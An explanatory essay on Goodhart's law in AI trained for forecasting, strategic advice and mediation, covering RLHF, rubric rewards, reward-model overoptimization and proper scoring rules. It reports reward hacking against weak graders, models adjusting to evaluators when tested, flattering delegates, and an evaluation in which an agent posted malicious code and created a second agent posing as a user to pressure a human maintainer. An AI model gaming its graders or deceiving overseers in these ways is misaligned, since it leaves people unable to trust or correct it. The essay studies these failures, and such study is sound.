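# Goodhart's law in AI trained for judgment, forecasting and mediation

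## Judgment, coordination and the signals used to train them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it as a target. It applies to AI because developers train AI systems by optimising scores, and for some kinds of work the score only loosely measures what they want. For example, a minister might ask an AI system whether a rival state will keep an arms treaty for the next five years, and the system might put the chance at 80 percent and give two pages of reasons. Nobody can grade that answer until the five years are up, and the company that built the system could not wait that long for each lesson while training it, so it had to use some other signal.

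The minister's question calls for forecasting, which means attaching probabilities to future events. *Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, outlines a tool for this. It would turn a loose question into one with a checkable answer, look up how often similar events have happened, search for current information and produce a probability. Strategic advice concerns what to do, such as whether the minister should insist on more inspections, and how the rival might respond. For this, Forethought imagines software that runs hundreds of simulated futures in text, with a "game master" program that determines the result of each actor's move.

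Mediation and negotiation tools help several parties reach a decision together. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI mediator that privately interviews 3 to 300 people, drafts a proposal, and redrafts it as they approve or complain. In a negotiation, each side would have its own AI delegate, and the delegates would bargain through a neutral system.

Code and mathematics are easier to train on. A programmer can run code against tests, and a program called a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof. Tests can miss bugs, but these tools usually supply ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real quality against which one can check a piece of work. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* attributes part of the strength of AI coding agents to this access to ground truth. For the treaty forecast, ground truth arrives only after five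 years. For the advice, some of it never arrives, because a minister who insists on inspections does not learn what would have happened without them. In a mediation, the parties may not even agree on what a good settlement would be. An earlier Forethought essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), adds that forecasting and strategy rely on messier evidence than engineering does, are harder to model precisely with mathematics and attract more political bias, though each of these differences has exceptions.

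### Training on a score

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. Developers then train it further, and one of their main methods is reinforcement learning. For each of many prompts, the model writes several answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, the score can record whether the final answer was right. Lambert (2025) remarks in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the gains carry over to questions the model has never seen, and to some new domains.

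The score is the only information the training algorithm has about a forecast's quality. If a wrong forecast in confident prose scores higher than a right one in dull prose, training makes confident wrong forecasts more likely.

Where no test exists, developers need a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality they want. The proxy is often the verdict of a grader, meaning the person, reward model or language model that scores an output. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people will probably prefer. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how graders would score an output. Finally, they train the first model with reinforcement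 learning, using the reward model's scores in place of the graders'.

Reward models commonly rest on an older statistical formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the result only if the people choosing can recognise it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous.

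Human choices are also expensive. Lambert estimates that each one costs about a dollar or more as of 2026, while a language model's verdict costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisier but less biased than AI feedback.

One way to constrain an AI grader is to have it score the reasoning against a written checklist, which produces a training signal called a rubric reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) explains how the score is calculated. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the weight of the merits present and the faults absent, divided by the total weight. Suppose a checklist for the treaty memo gives 3 points for setting out the inspection terms, 2 for reviewing the rival's past compliance, 1 for stating a probability, and 2 for not ignoring the rival's domestic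 politics. A memo that skips past compliance but does everything else earns 6 points out of 8, or 0.75. A memo could meet every criterion and score 1.0 but still be wrong about the treaty.

Developers compute an outcome reward from what happened in the world, such as whether a forecast event took place, rather than from a grader's opinion. This brings back the problem of the five-year wait, unless they choose events that happen sooner.

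### Four substitute signals

For work like the minister's, developers have four signals within reach.

| Signal | In the treaty case | Quality it stands for | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader approval | An official, or a second AI model, rates the memo | Soundness of the advice | The grader can judge clarity and coverage but does not know what the rival will do |
| Quickly resolving questions | Developers score forecasts of next week's votes and troop movements | Accuracy about events years away | A change of government or of military technology hardly figures in a one-week question |
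| Result of a decision | The minister insists on inspections and the treaty survives the year | Quality of the decision, given what people could know at the time | Luck affects the result, and nobody sees where the other choice would have led |
| Participants' agreement or satisfaction | Both delegations sign a text and rate the mediator highly | A fair settlement that serves both sides and lasts | Delegations can sign vague wording, or approve terms that later hurt them |

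Training signals based on quickly resolving questions or the results of decisions use real events, though not quite the events that matter. Approval of a memo or agreement to a settlement records only how people reacted, even though the signal is about the very memo or settlement being evaluated.

The weakness of approval as a training signal is that a developer can find out whether an AI system persuaded someone far more easily than whether it persuaded them of something true, as Forethought argued in a 2024 essay. Forethought worries most about conceptual research, where people are poor at judging in the moment whether an explanation clarifies a matter or merely satisfies them. Training that rewards what people find helpful could then end up rewarding persuasiveness.

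Forecasts are harder to use for training when the resolution horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the answer, is long. A developer can collect thousands of results in a month from one-week forecasts, but will have replaced the model several times before a five-year forecast resolves. Forethought suggests a partial solution, which is to train a model only on text from before some past date and then ask it about later events whose outcomes are already known. The details can be awkward, but this would let developers check long-range forecasts immediately.

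The problem is harder to fix for strategic advice. Forethought notes that nobody can check a tool's scenarios about 2030 until 2030. Developers can test the tool on historical situations, look for inconsistencies or compare its output with expert opinion, but none of these checks fully settles whether the tool has captured how events unfold or only produced a coherent story.

In mediation, the proxy is people's approval, and it is part of the procedure because the mediator redrafts its text until people approve it. Forethought considers it an unsolved problem to build delegates that serve a person's best interests rather than simply flattering them for short-term gratification. Agreement can also mislead as a signal, because parties sometimes gain by misrepresenting their position to a mediator, and a text that everyone signs may therefore rest partly on false statements.

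### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting does have exact measures once the answers are in. The most common is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent to each of two events:

The first event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
The second does not: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

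The average Brier score is 0.34. Lower is better, so this forecaster did worse than someone who answered 50 percent both times, which scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time, and so on for every probability. Calibration alone does not make her forecasts useful. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who announces a 30 percent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing about which days will be wet. Her Brier score is 0.21, while a forecaster who could tell the wet days from the dry ones would score close to zero.

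Neither measure helps much with a single treaty. The 80 percent forecast will score 0.04 or 0.64 depending on what the rival does, and neither score shows whether 80 percent was a sensible estimate. Judging that requires many comparable forecasts, which is a large part of why questions that resolve quickly are appealing.

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to adopt targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. There are several ways to measure that quantity, and each country picked the one that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust might explain some of it, but the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

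Goodhart made the point at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published his revised paper, on British monetary management, the following year. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

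Strathern's sentence drops Goodhart's "tend to", a hedge worth keeping for AI training. Goodhart had in mind people who change their behaviour to meet a target, and officials who like to report success and may overlook some manipulation. In AI training, the effect can occur without such motives, because the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that score well for the wrong reason. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define the effect as optimisation causing a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They separate four mechanisms behind it and argue that it matters more as the optimisation gets stronger. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model gets better at earning the score on new examples too,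 but the score was the wrong thing to optimise.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using a weak AI model to grade its answers against rubrics. At regular intervals, a panel of three stronger models graded the answers against the same rubrics. The weak grader's scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the weak grader newly credited, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent. With a stronger grader, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement. The panel can also be wrong, although its members agree with human graders about as much as human graders agree with one another.

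How much Goodhart's law affects these tools depends on the grader and on how hard developers optimize. Forethought thinks most tools can become fairly useful without running into the problem, because the underlying models already make generally sensible judgements. It expects the problem to arise when developers try to make the tools very good.

### Three views of AI judgment

One of three broad views of where this leads is that weak signals will produce unsound judgment. Heavy training on approval, forecasting questions that resolve quickly, or satisfaction would yield advice that scores higher and higher without getting better, and people would not notice because they cannot check it. Forethought calls this danger "epistemic misalignment".

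Another view is that training on actual outcomes can teach a model real judgment. A forecasting question resolves the same way regardless of how well the forecast is written, and a model that has learned to weigh evidence on thousands of such questions may do the same on longer ones. Although Forethought worries about conceptual work, it expects automated research to improve forecasting tools without severe ground-truth problems.

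The remaining view is that more detailed checklists, and stronger models to apply them, can make up for the lack of verifiable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, covers their spread to tasks with no verifiable answer and includes work in which combining rubric rewards with verifiable rewards outperformed using either alone.

Evidence could help settle much of this disagreement. The case for training on outcomes depends on what a model learns from questions that close within days, and on whether accuracy over a week predicts accuracy over five years. Hopes for better graders depend on whether convincing rationales (the written reasoning that comes with forecasts) tend to be accurate, and on how much graders favour confident and agreeable advice regardless of its merits. For strategic advice, the question is how much can be learned about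 a decision from a single result. For mediation, it is whether people who sign a text and say they are satisfied have got a good settlement. The most pessimistic predictions also assume that unsound judgment would go unnoticed, so they depend partly on whether anyone can detect it without knowing the right answer.

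## The case that weak signals will produce unsound judgment

Pessimists about AI judgment mostly accept that AI systems will keep getting better at mathematics and code, but they worry that progress in other fields will be slower. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on AI and philosophy, has long argued that AI may lag most in philosophy and long-range strategy, because training needs either huge amounts of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, and these fields have neither. People also don't understand philosophical reasoning well enough to specify what a model should learn.

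In a comment under *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence*, an essay on AI advisers, Dai attributes the problem to a shortage of data. A model learns less from each example than a person does, so developers compensate by using more examples. They can do that in games, mathematics and code, but there have been few arms treaties to learn from. The essay's author agreed that something would have to change, and suggested collecting data on good "fuzzy reasoning" or building systems around the models to draw out better thinking.

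Dai thinks AI could even slow philosophy and strategy down in absolute terms. If models become better at producing plausible arguments and persuading people of them than at finding correct ones, these fields will accumulate persuasive mistakes. But he has also suggested that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because scientists may have to wait for experiments, while philosophers and strategists mostly do not. He was unsure what to conclude from this. The extra speed would help only if the faster thinking were sound.

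Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, gave an early version of the argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. They cannot use the same trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because no result shows whether he judged well. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to get better at persuading people much faster than at helping them think.

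Christiano's Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 were much starker. He put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). That forecast concerns AI systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can stop, which is a bigger claim than that AI will give bad advice. The forecast and the argument about judgment share a description of training. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the lectures' host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, hold that RLHF gives a model an incentive to score highly rather than to help. Christiano added that models can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

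John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, worries about "slop", meaning work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. According to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, he thinks the median path to disaster runs through slop rather than AI systems that scheme against people. In his scenario, a laboratory asks an AI system how to keep a far more capable successor safe, gets a convincing answer that does not work, and builds the successor anyway. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* condenses the worry to "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that people who cannot do the research themselves will train a model to repeat their mistakes. They only have to grade the research, not produce it, but that advantage may be small.

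A comment under *Anti-Slop Interventions?* makes the good objection that if the AI system produces slop, its ideas for improving itself should be slop too, so the dangerous successor would never arrive. The scenario works only if self-improvement is easier to check than safety. That is plausible, since a developer can measure whether a new design makes training cheaper.

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed attributes AI's weakness at strategy to the written record it learns from. Programmers leave behind their code, but negotiators and executives leave mostly commentary, so training a model on their field resembles training a chess program on articles about chess. His example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of published advice. He says Claude writes compellingly about the game but plays it rather badly, because training rewarded "advice that looks good". This is an offhand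 observation, not an experiment. Reed does think that using AI widely in the real economy would supply the missing signal.

### Choosing by a noisy score

These writers argue mostly in words, but part of the mechanism is simple enough to calculate. In the most basic of Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law, which they call regressional, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the error in that score.

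Suppose the minister's office has an AI system write 1,000 memos on the treaty and keeps the one that a grader scores highest. Let V be a memo's true quality, e the grader's error and U = V + e the score. Assume that V and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. For normal variables, the best estimate of V given U is a straight line through zero whose slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Because V and e are independent, the covariance is var(V) and the variance of U is var(V) + var(e), which gives:

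E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(e))

If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 2, scores have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning memo scores about 7.25 on average. A fifth of that is quality, so the memo's expected true quality is 1.45, compared with 3.24 if the grader were perfect.

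| Memos to choose from | Expected quality with a perfect grader | Expected quality with the noisy grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.17 |

Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable, since every inexact measure has it. It is also fairly mild. The office badly overestimates the winning memo, but it still gets a better memo than it would by picking at random, and considering more candidates still helps.

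The assumption that the errors are normally distributed matters a great deal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If the tails are heavy, further optimisation can become useless or even harmful to the goal.

To see why, we can keep V as before but let the error follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are far more common. A memo that scores 3 then has an expected quality of about 1.0, one that scores 10 about 0.4, and one that scores 100 only about 0.04. Errors of 10 are unusual, but true quality almost never reaches 10, so a very high score almost always comes from a large error. The best of 1,000 memos typically scores around 10, and the best of a million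 around 100. Searching through more memos therefore gives the office a worse one, and in the limit its choice is no better than a random pick.

A rare trick that gets an enormous score from a grader, whatever the memo's content, would produce errors like these. Checklist scores between 0 and 1 cannot reach 100, but the problem can take another form, with many flawed memos tied for the top score.

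### When optimisation changes the relationship

In the regressional case, the link between score and quality stays the same during optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant's other variants cover cases where optimising changes that link or moves to a region where the link never held.

An extremal failure occurs when a proxy that worked in the ordinary range fails far outside it. This can happen because the people who built the measure had seen too narrow a range of cases, or because the world works differently at the extreme. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. In mediation, a reward model might learn from ordinary negotiations in which fairer drafts won more approval. If a developer then trains an AI mediator to get the highest approval possible, it may settle on wording so vague that each delegation can interpret it as a victory.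 The text would then get near-maximum approval without resolving the dispute.

In a causal failure, someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who changes the marks. Officials who know a region well tend to forecast it accurately and write about it in specific detail, so detail is a fair sign of accuracy in officials' memos. Training a model to add detail does not give it the knowledge that made detail a good sign.

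In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. A delegation that knows the mediator will redraft until everyone approves has a reason to complain about terms it would accept. Manheim and Garrabrant compare cases like this to a supposed episode in colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The AI system can also be the adversary. Field retells an example Christiano gave in Toronto, from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Claude. An agent had posted malicious code to complete a challenge. To get past a human maintainer, it created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. The agent wanted the maintainer's consent, not a training score, but a mediator or adviser that could pressure its graders would have the same opportunity.

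An office that picks the best of 1,000 finished memos mainly faces the regressional and extremal problems, which can arise from selection alone. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, so it can produce causal failures as well.

### Optimising against a reward model

The best-known measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how the real quality of a language model's output changes as the model is trained to score higher on a reward model. Collecting human judgments at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

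The proxy scores kept rising. The gold scores rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

Picking the best of n answers: gold score = d(α − βd)
Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here d measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects how much the proxy helps at the start, and β reflects how quickly that benefit declines. Both constants differ between methods. When picking the best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more data, produced higher peak gold scores.

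Normally distributed, independent errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors choosing from more answers always helps a little. So the proxies' errors must have had heavier tails, or the optimised models must have produced kinds of answers on which the proxies were wrong.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and scored answers conservatively, for example by using the lowest score any model gave. In a setup much like Gao's, this practically eliminated the decline when picking the best of n answers, and also in reinforcement learning once they added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce the problem but don't remove it, because their reward models often share errors. Rafailov and colleagues (2024)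 found similar declines in training methods that have no separate reward model.

Developers commonly penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that this penalty protects quality when errors in the reward are independent and light-tailed, but that with heavy-tailed errors a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward and be no more useful than before. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which is good news for ordinary RLHF, but they warned that other sources of reward might not be.

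The 2022 curves show that the decline can happen, but they are less useful as a forecast for any current system, because they came from models that are small by today's standards and used another model, the "gold" model, as the measure of truth. A better grader can also delay the problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, a stronger grader kept undeserved credit roughly level. But for treaty advice, a developer has no gold model to show where true quality peaks.

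### Effort moves to what pays

Employers face a related problem with pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmström and Milgrom consider an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured duties increases effort on them but, if the duties compete for time and attention, reduces effort on the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. In such cases a flat wage can be better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure part of the job well.

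In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines a mathematical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which resources are limited and a proxy includes only some of the features that matter. If the proxy is fully optimised, every feature it omits falls to its lowest possible value, because any resources still spent on that feature could have raised the score.

Neth illustrates this with happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, and the available resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. The best achievable point is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who starts at 3 of each and then maximises happiness alone ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25.

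Starting from 2 of each, however, the same single-minded policy raises the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Neth takes this as a limit on the argument. Neglect does net harm only if people lose more on the unmeasured features than they gain on the measured ones, which depends on the starting point and how low the unmeasured features can fall.

Some of this competition remains for an AI system, though perhaps less than in a school, because the system does not get tired. A two-page memo has limited space, so a sentence that makes the advice sound decisive may replace one that explains what would change it. Other qualities conflict directly, since a grader who rewards firm conclusions will give lower marks to an honest "nobody knows".

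Training in fields where answers can be checked may also affect a model's work in other fields. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate*, an essay that builds on Dai's argument, notes that mathematical training usually gives "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with even a 5 percent chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing. The essay cites OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that made up answers to 33 percent of factual questions about people, compared with 16 percent for its predecessor. It also suggests that such training worsens a model's writing and narrows the range of ideas it produces, though researchers dispute the evidence for the narrowing. Whether these effects damage philosophical or strategic work is still a guess. The essay's author knows of no test that compares versions of a model from different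 stages of training on such work. The author considers forecasting the easiest of these skills to repair.

### What the argument needs

The pessimistic conclusion requires errors that a model can exploit. Random errors are a weaker threat, because a developer can average them out. If 16 graders with independent errors scored each of the 1,000 memos, the standard deviation of the average error would fall from 2 to 0.5, and the expected quality of the winner would rise from 1.45 to about 2.9. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the graders share, such as a preference for confident prose. Pessimists expect shared, predictable biases like this in work that is hard to check.

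The argument also requires enough optimisation to reach those errors. Under light optimisation, a poor measure is better than none, as the noisy grader's choice among ten memos shows. Developers can also stop early, and Forethought's view that most tools will become fairly useful before Goodhart's law causes trouble rests on a similar assumption. But to stop at the right time, developers need to know when quality has begun to fall. If they have only the proxy, they will see their score still rising, and they may feel pressure to continue because a competitor's score is rising too.

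Finally, the argument requires that nothing corrects the result later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith restates one version of the opposing view, that people can evaluate almost anything by waiting for it to fail and noticing. Software has a check of this kind, because people who work with the code can tell when a proxy is wrong. Reed mentions that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark.

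For other kinds of judgment, the outcome takes a long time to arrive or, as with the single treaty forecast, does not show whether the judgment was sound. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* notes that confirming a scientific theory can take decades or centuries, and that the better theory may make worse predictions in the meantime. Forethought considers the worst cases to be decisions that are never corrected, such as handing the future to digital minds that are not in fact conscious.

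*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* observes that oversight is comparatively easy when a person can read what an AI system did and see whether it was acceptable. It becomes hard when the system is smarter than its overseers and they have no ground truth. One hope is that a model that learns to reason well on problems with known answers will also reason well on problems without them. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objects that the right ways of reasoning may differ between the two kinds of problem. If they do, a model's long record of correct proofs would be weak evidence that a memo it writes about a treaty is sound.

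## The case that real outcomes can train real judgment

Dai complains that long-range strategy offers too little data and that feedback comes too late. Researchers who train AI forecasters reply that the news provides plenty of data and timely feedback. Every week governments fall or survive, courts rule and prices move, and each event settles a question that someone could have asked beforehand. A developer who scores a model on thousands of these questions does not need a theory of good political reasoning.

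Benjamin Turtel and his co-authors, most of them at the forecasting company Lightning Rod Labs, have developed this approach in several papers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues also pursue it in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), and hope it will improve reasoning under uncertainty in general. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He thinks the open problem is how far that skill extends.

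The reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver apply this view more broadly. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they want health assistants and teaching agents to learn from measurable signals such as resting heart rate or test results, not only from human ratings. Those signals are still proxies, since a student can pass a test without understanding the subject, whereas in forecasting the outcome is the answer to the question asked.

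The case depends on a proper scoring rule and on training questions that do not give away their answers and that somewhat resemble the decisions that matter.

### Why exaggeration does not pay

The Brier score depends only on the stated probability and the outcome, so a persuasive memo that can win over a grader cannot improve it. A forecaster could still try to cheat by stating a probability she does not believe. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier, in 1950, as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

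Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and costs her (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and costs her q². Her expected loss is:

L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as:

L(q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast. Even a perfect forecaster incurs this expected loss, because the event is uncertain. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is smallest when the forecaster states the true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper when only the honest forecast gives the best expected score. By the same algebra, a forecaster who does not know p minimizes the loss she expects by stating her own belief.

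If the true chance is 70 percent, a forecast of 70 percent has an expected loss of 0.21. The expected loss is 0.25 for a forecast of either 50 or 90 percent, and 0.30 for a forecast of 100 percent.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, the expected loss in the same example would be 0.7 − 0.4q, and the forecaster would do best by forecasting 100 percent. Rewarding a model only for being on the right side of 50 percent has a related flaw, because forecasts of 51 and 99 percent earn the same reward. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes this point about rewarding correctness alone.

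Developers can also choose among proper scores. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 80 percent scores −1.61 and a forecast of 99 percent scores −4.61, whereas the Brier losses are 0.64 and 0.98. The logarithmic score therefore penalizes near-certain forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) found that five proper scores produced somewhat different forecasters, although under all five a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

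### The future as a label

In machine learning, a label is the right answer attached to a training example, and a person often has to supply it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-as-Label* that the passage of time can provide labels without anyone having to write them.

One of their later questions asks whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or termination of its 50 percent tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model receives only news published up to 15 January and outputs a probability. A separate program, the resolver, checks later news and records whether the announcement came, and a formula then scores the forecast. This can all happen after March, as in Forethought's suggestion for long-range forecasts, provided the model's original training text ends before the event.

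The resolver may itself be a language model, but unlike a model that grades a memo using the same information as the memo's writer, it has information about what happened. It also never sees the forecast. Turtel and colleagues argue that its mistakes therefore add noise that the forecaster can't exploit. That seems right about persuasion, but less so about consistent errors. If a resolver keeps missing events that reporters ignored, a model could learn to forecast news coverage instead of events.

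The procedure is cheap. Chandak and colleagues had one language model draft up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. A second model discarded unclear questions and rewrote those that revealed their answers. The roughly 52,000 questions that remained cost $2,200 in total. That is about four cents each, far less than Lambert's estimate for a single human choice. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, in which AI agents forecast unresolved events and receive their reward once the outcomes are known.

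Leaked answers would ruin the training, because a model would earn its reward by finding the answer instead of forecasting it. Some leaks are hard to spot. For example, a developer might collect questions that have already resolved, including one that asks whether a minister will resign by the end of next year. That question can resolve "no" only at the deadline, so if it is in the collection before then, the minister must have resigned. A model trained on many such questions would learn to say yes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, kept questions of this kind out of their test set. They also showed the model each training question only once, because it would already have learned the answer by a second pass.

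The method limits how far ahead a model can be trained to forecast, because questions have to fall between the end of its training text and the present, which is a short period for a recent model. In the 2026 comparison of scoring rules, the questions ran from 7 to 90 days. A five-year question would need a model whose knowledge stopped five years ago. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for training forecasters on a much larger scale, but acknowledge that older models are weaker. They suggest adding past events that a model remembers poorly, or invented news reports in which events turned out the other way. Whether this would improve forecasting in general is an open question.

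### Luck and averages

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) states the usual objection that a lucky guess may be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. People who train on outcomes accept this but reply that luck averages out over many questions.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at predicting an event whose true chance is 70 percent, and forecasts 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. Each attempt's reward is its Brier score with a minus sign. The training algorithm subtracts the average of the four rewards from each one, then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

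| Forecast | Result if the event happens | Result if it does not | Average result | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

On any single question, the wrong attempt gains the most. If the event happens, it is the 90 percent attempt, and if the event does not happen, it is the 60 percent attempt. Over many similar questions, the 70 percent attempt gains the most.

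Outcomes have an advantage over graders, whose shared biases remain after averaging. An outcome counts as 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is exactly p. If the true chance is 70 percent, the observed frequency typically differs from it by 46 percentage points for one question, 4.6 for a hundred and less than half a point for ten thousand.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this on a small scale in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They invented 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category a hidden rate of "yes" answers, and trained a toy model on the answers alone. With some algorithms, its forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by about half a percentage point on average.

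A popular version of the algorithm also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which spoils the result. With that step, shown in the last column of the table, the 90 percent attempt does best. Dividing inflates the gain from confidence when the event happens, because the four rewards are then close together, and shrinks the penalty when it doesn't, because they are then far apart. So a proper score is not enough if a later step in training distorts it. Turtel and Chandak both leave this division out of their recent training methods.

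Averaging also needs many comparable cases. Lee and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, held every four years. They suggest that for rare events like these, the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, can be a better training target than the outcome. For common events the outcome is better, because market prices contain their own errors.

The cases should be fairly independent as well. Questions about growth, employment and share prices may all depend on the same recession. If the outcomes of 10,000 questions have a correlation of just 0.01 with one another, they give an estimate of their average rate that is only about as precise as one from 99 independent questions.

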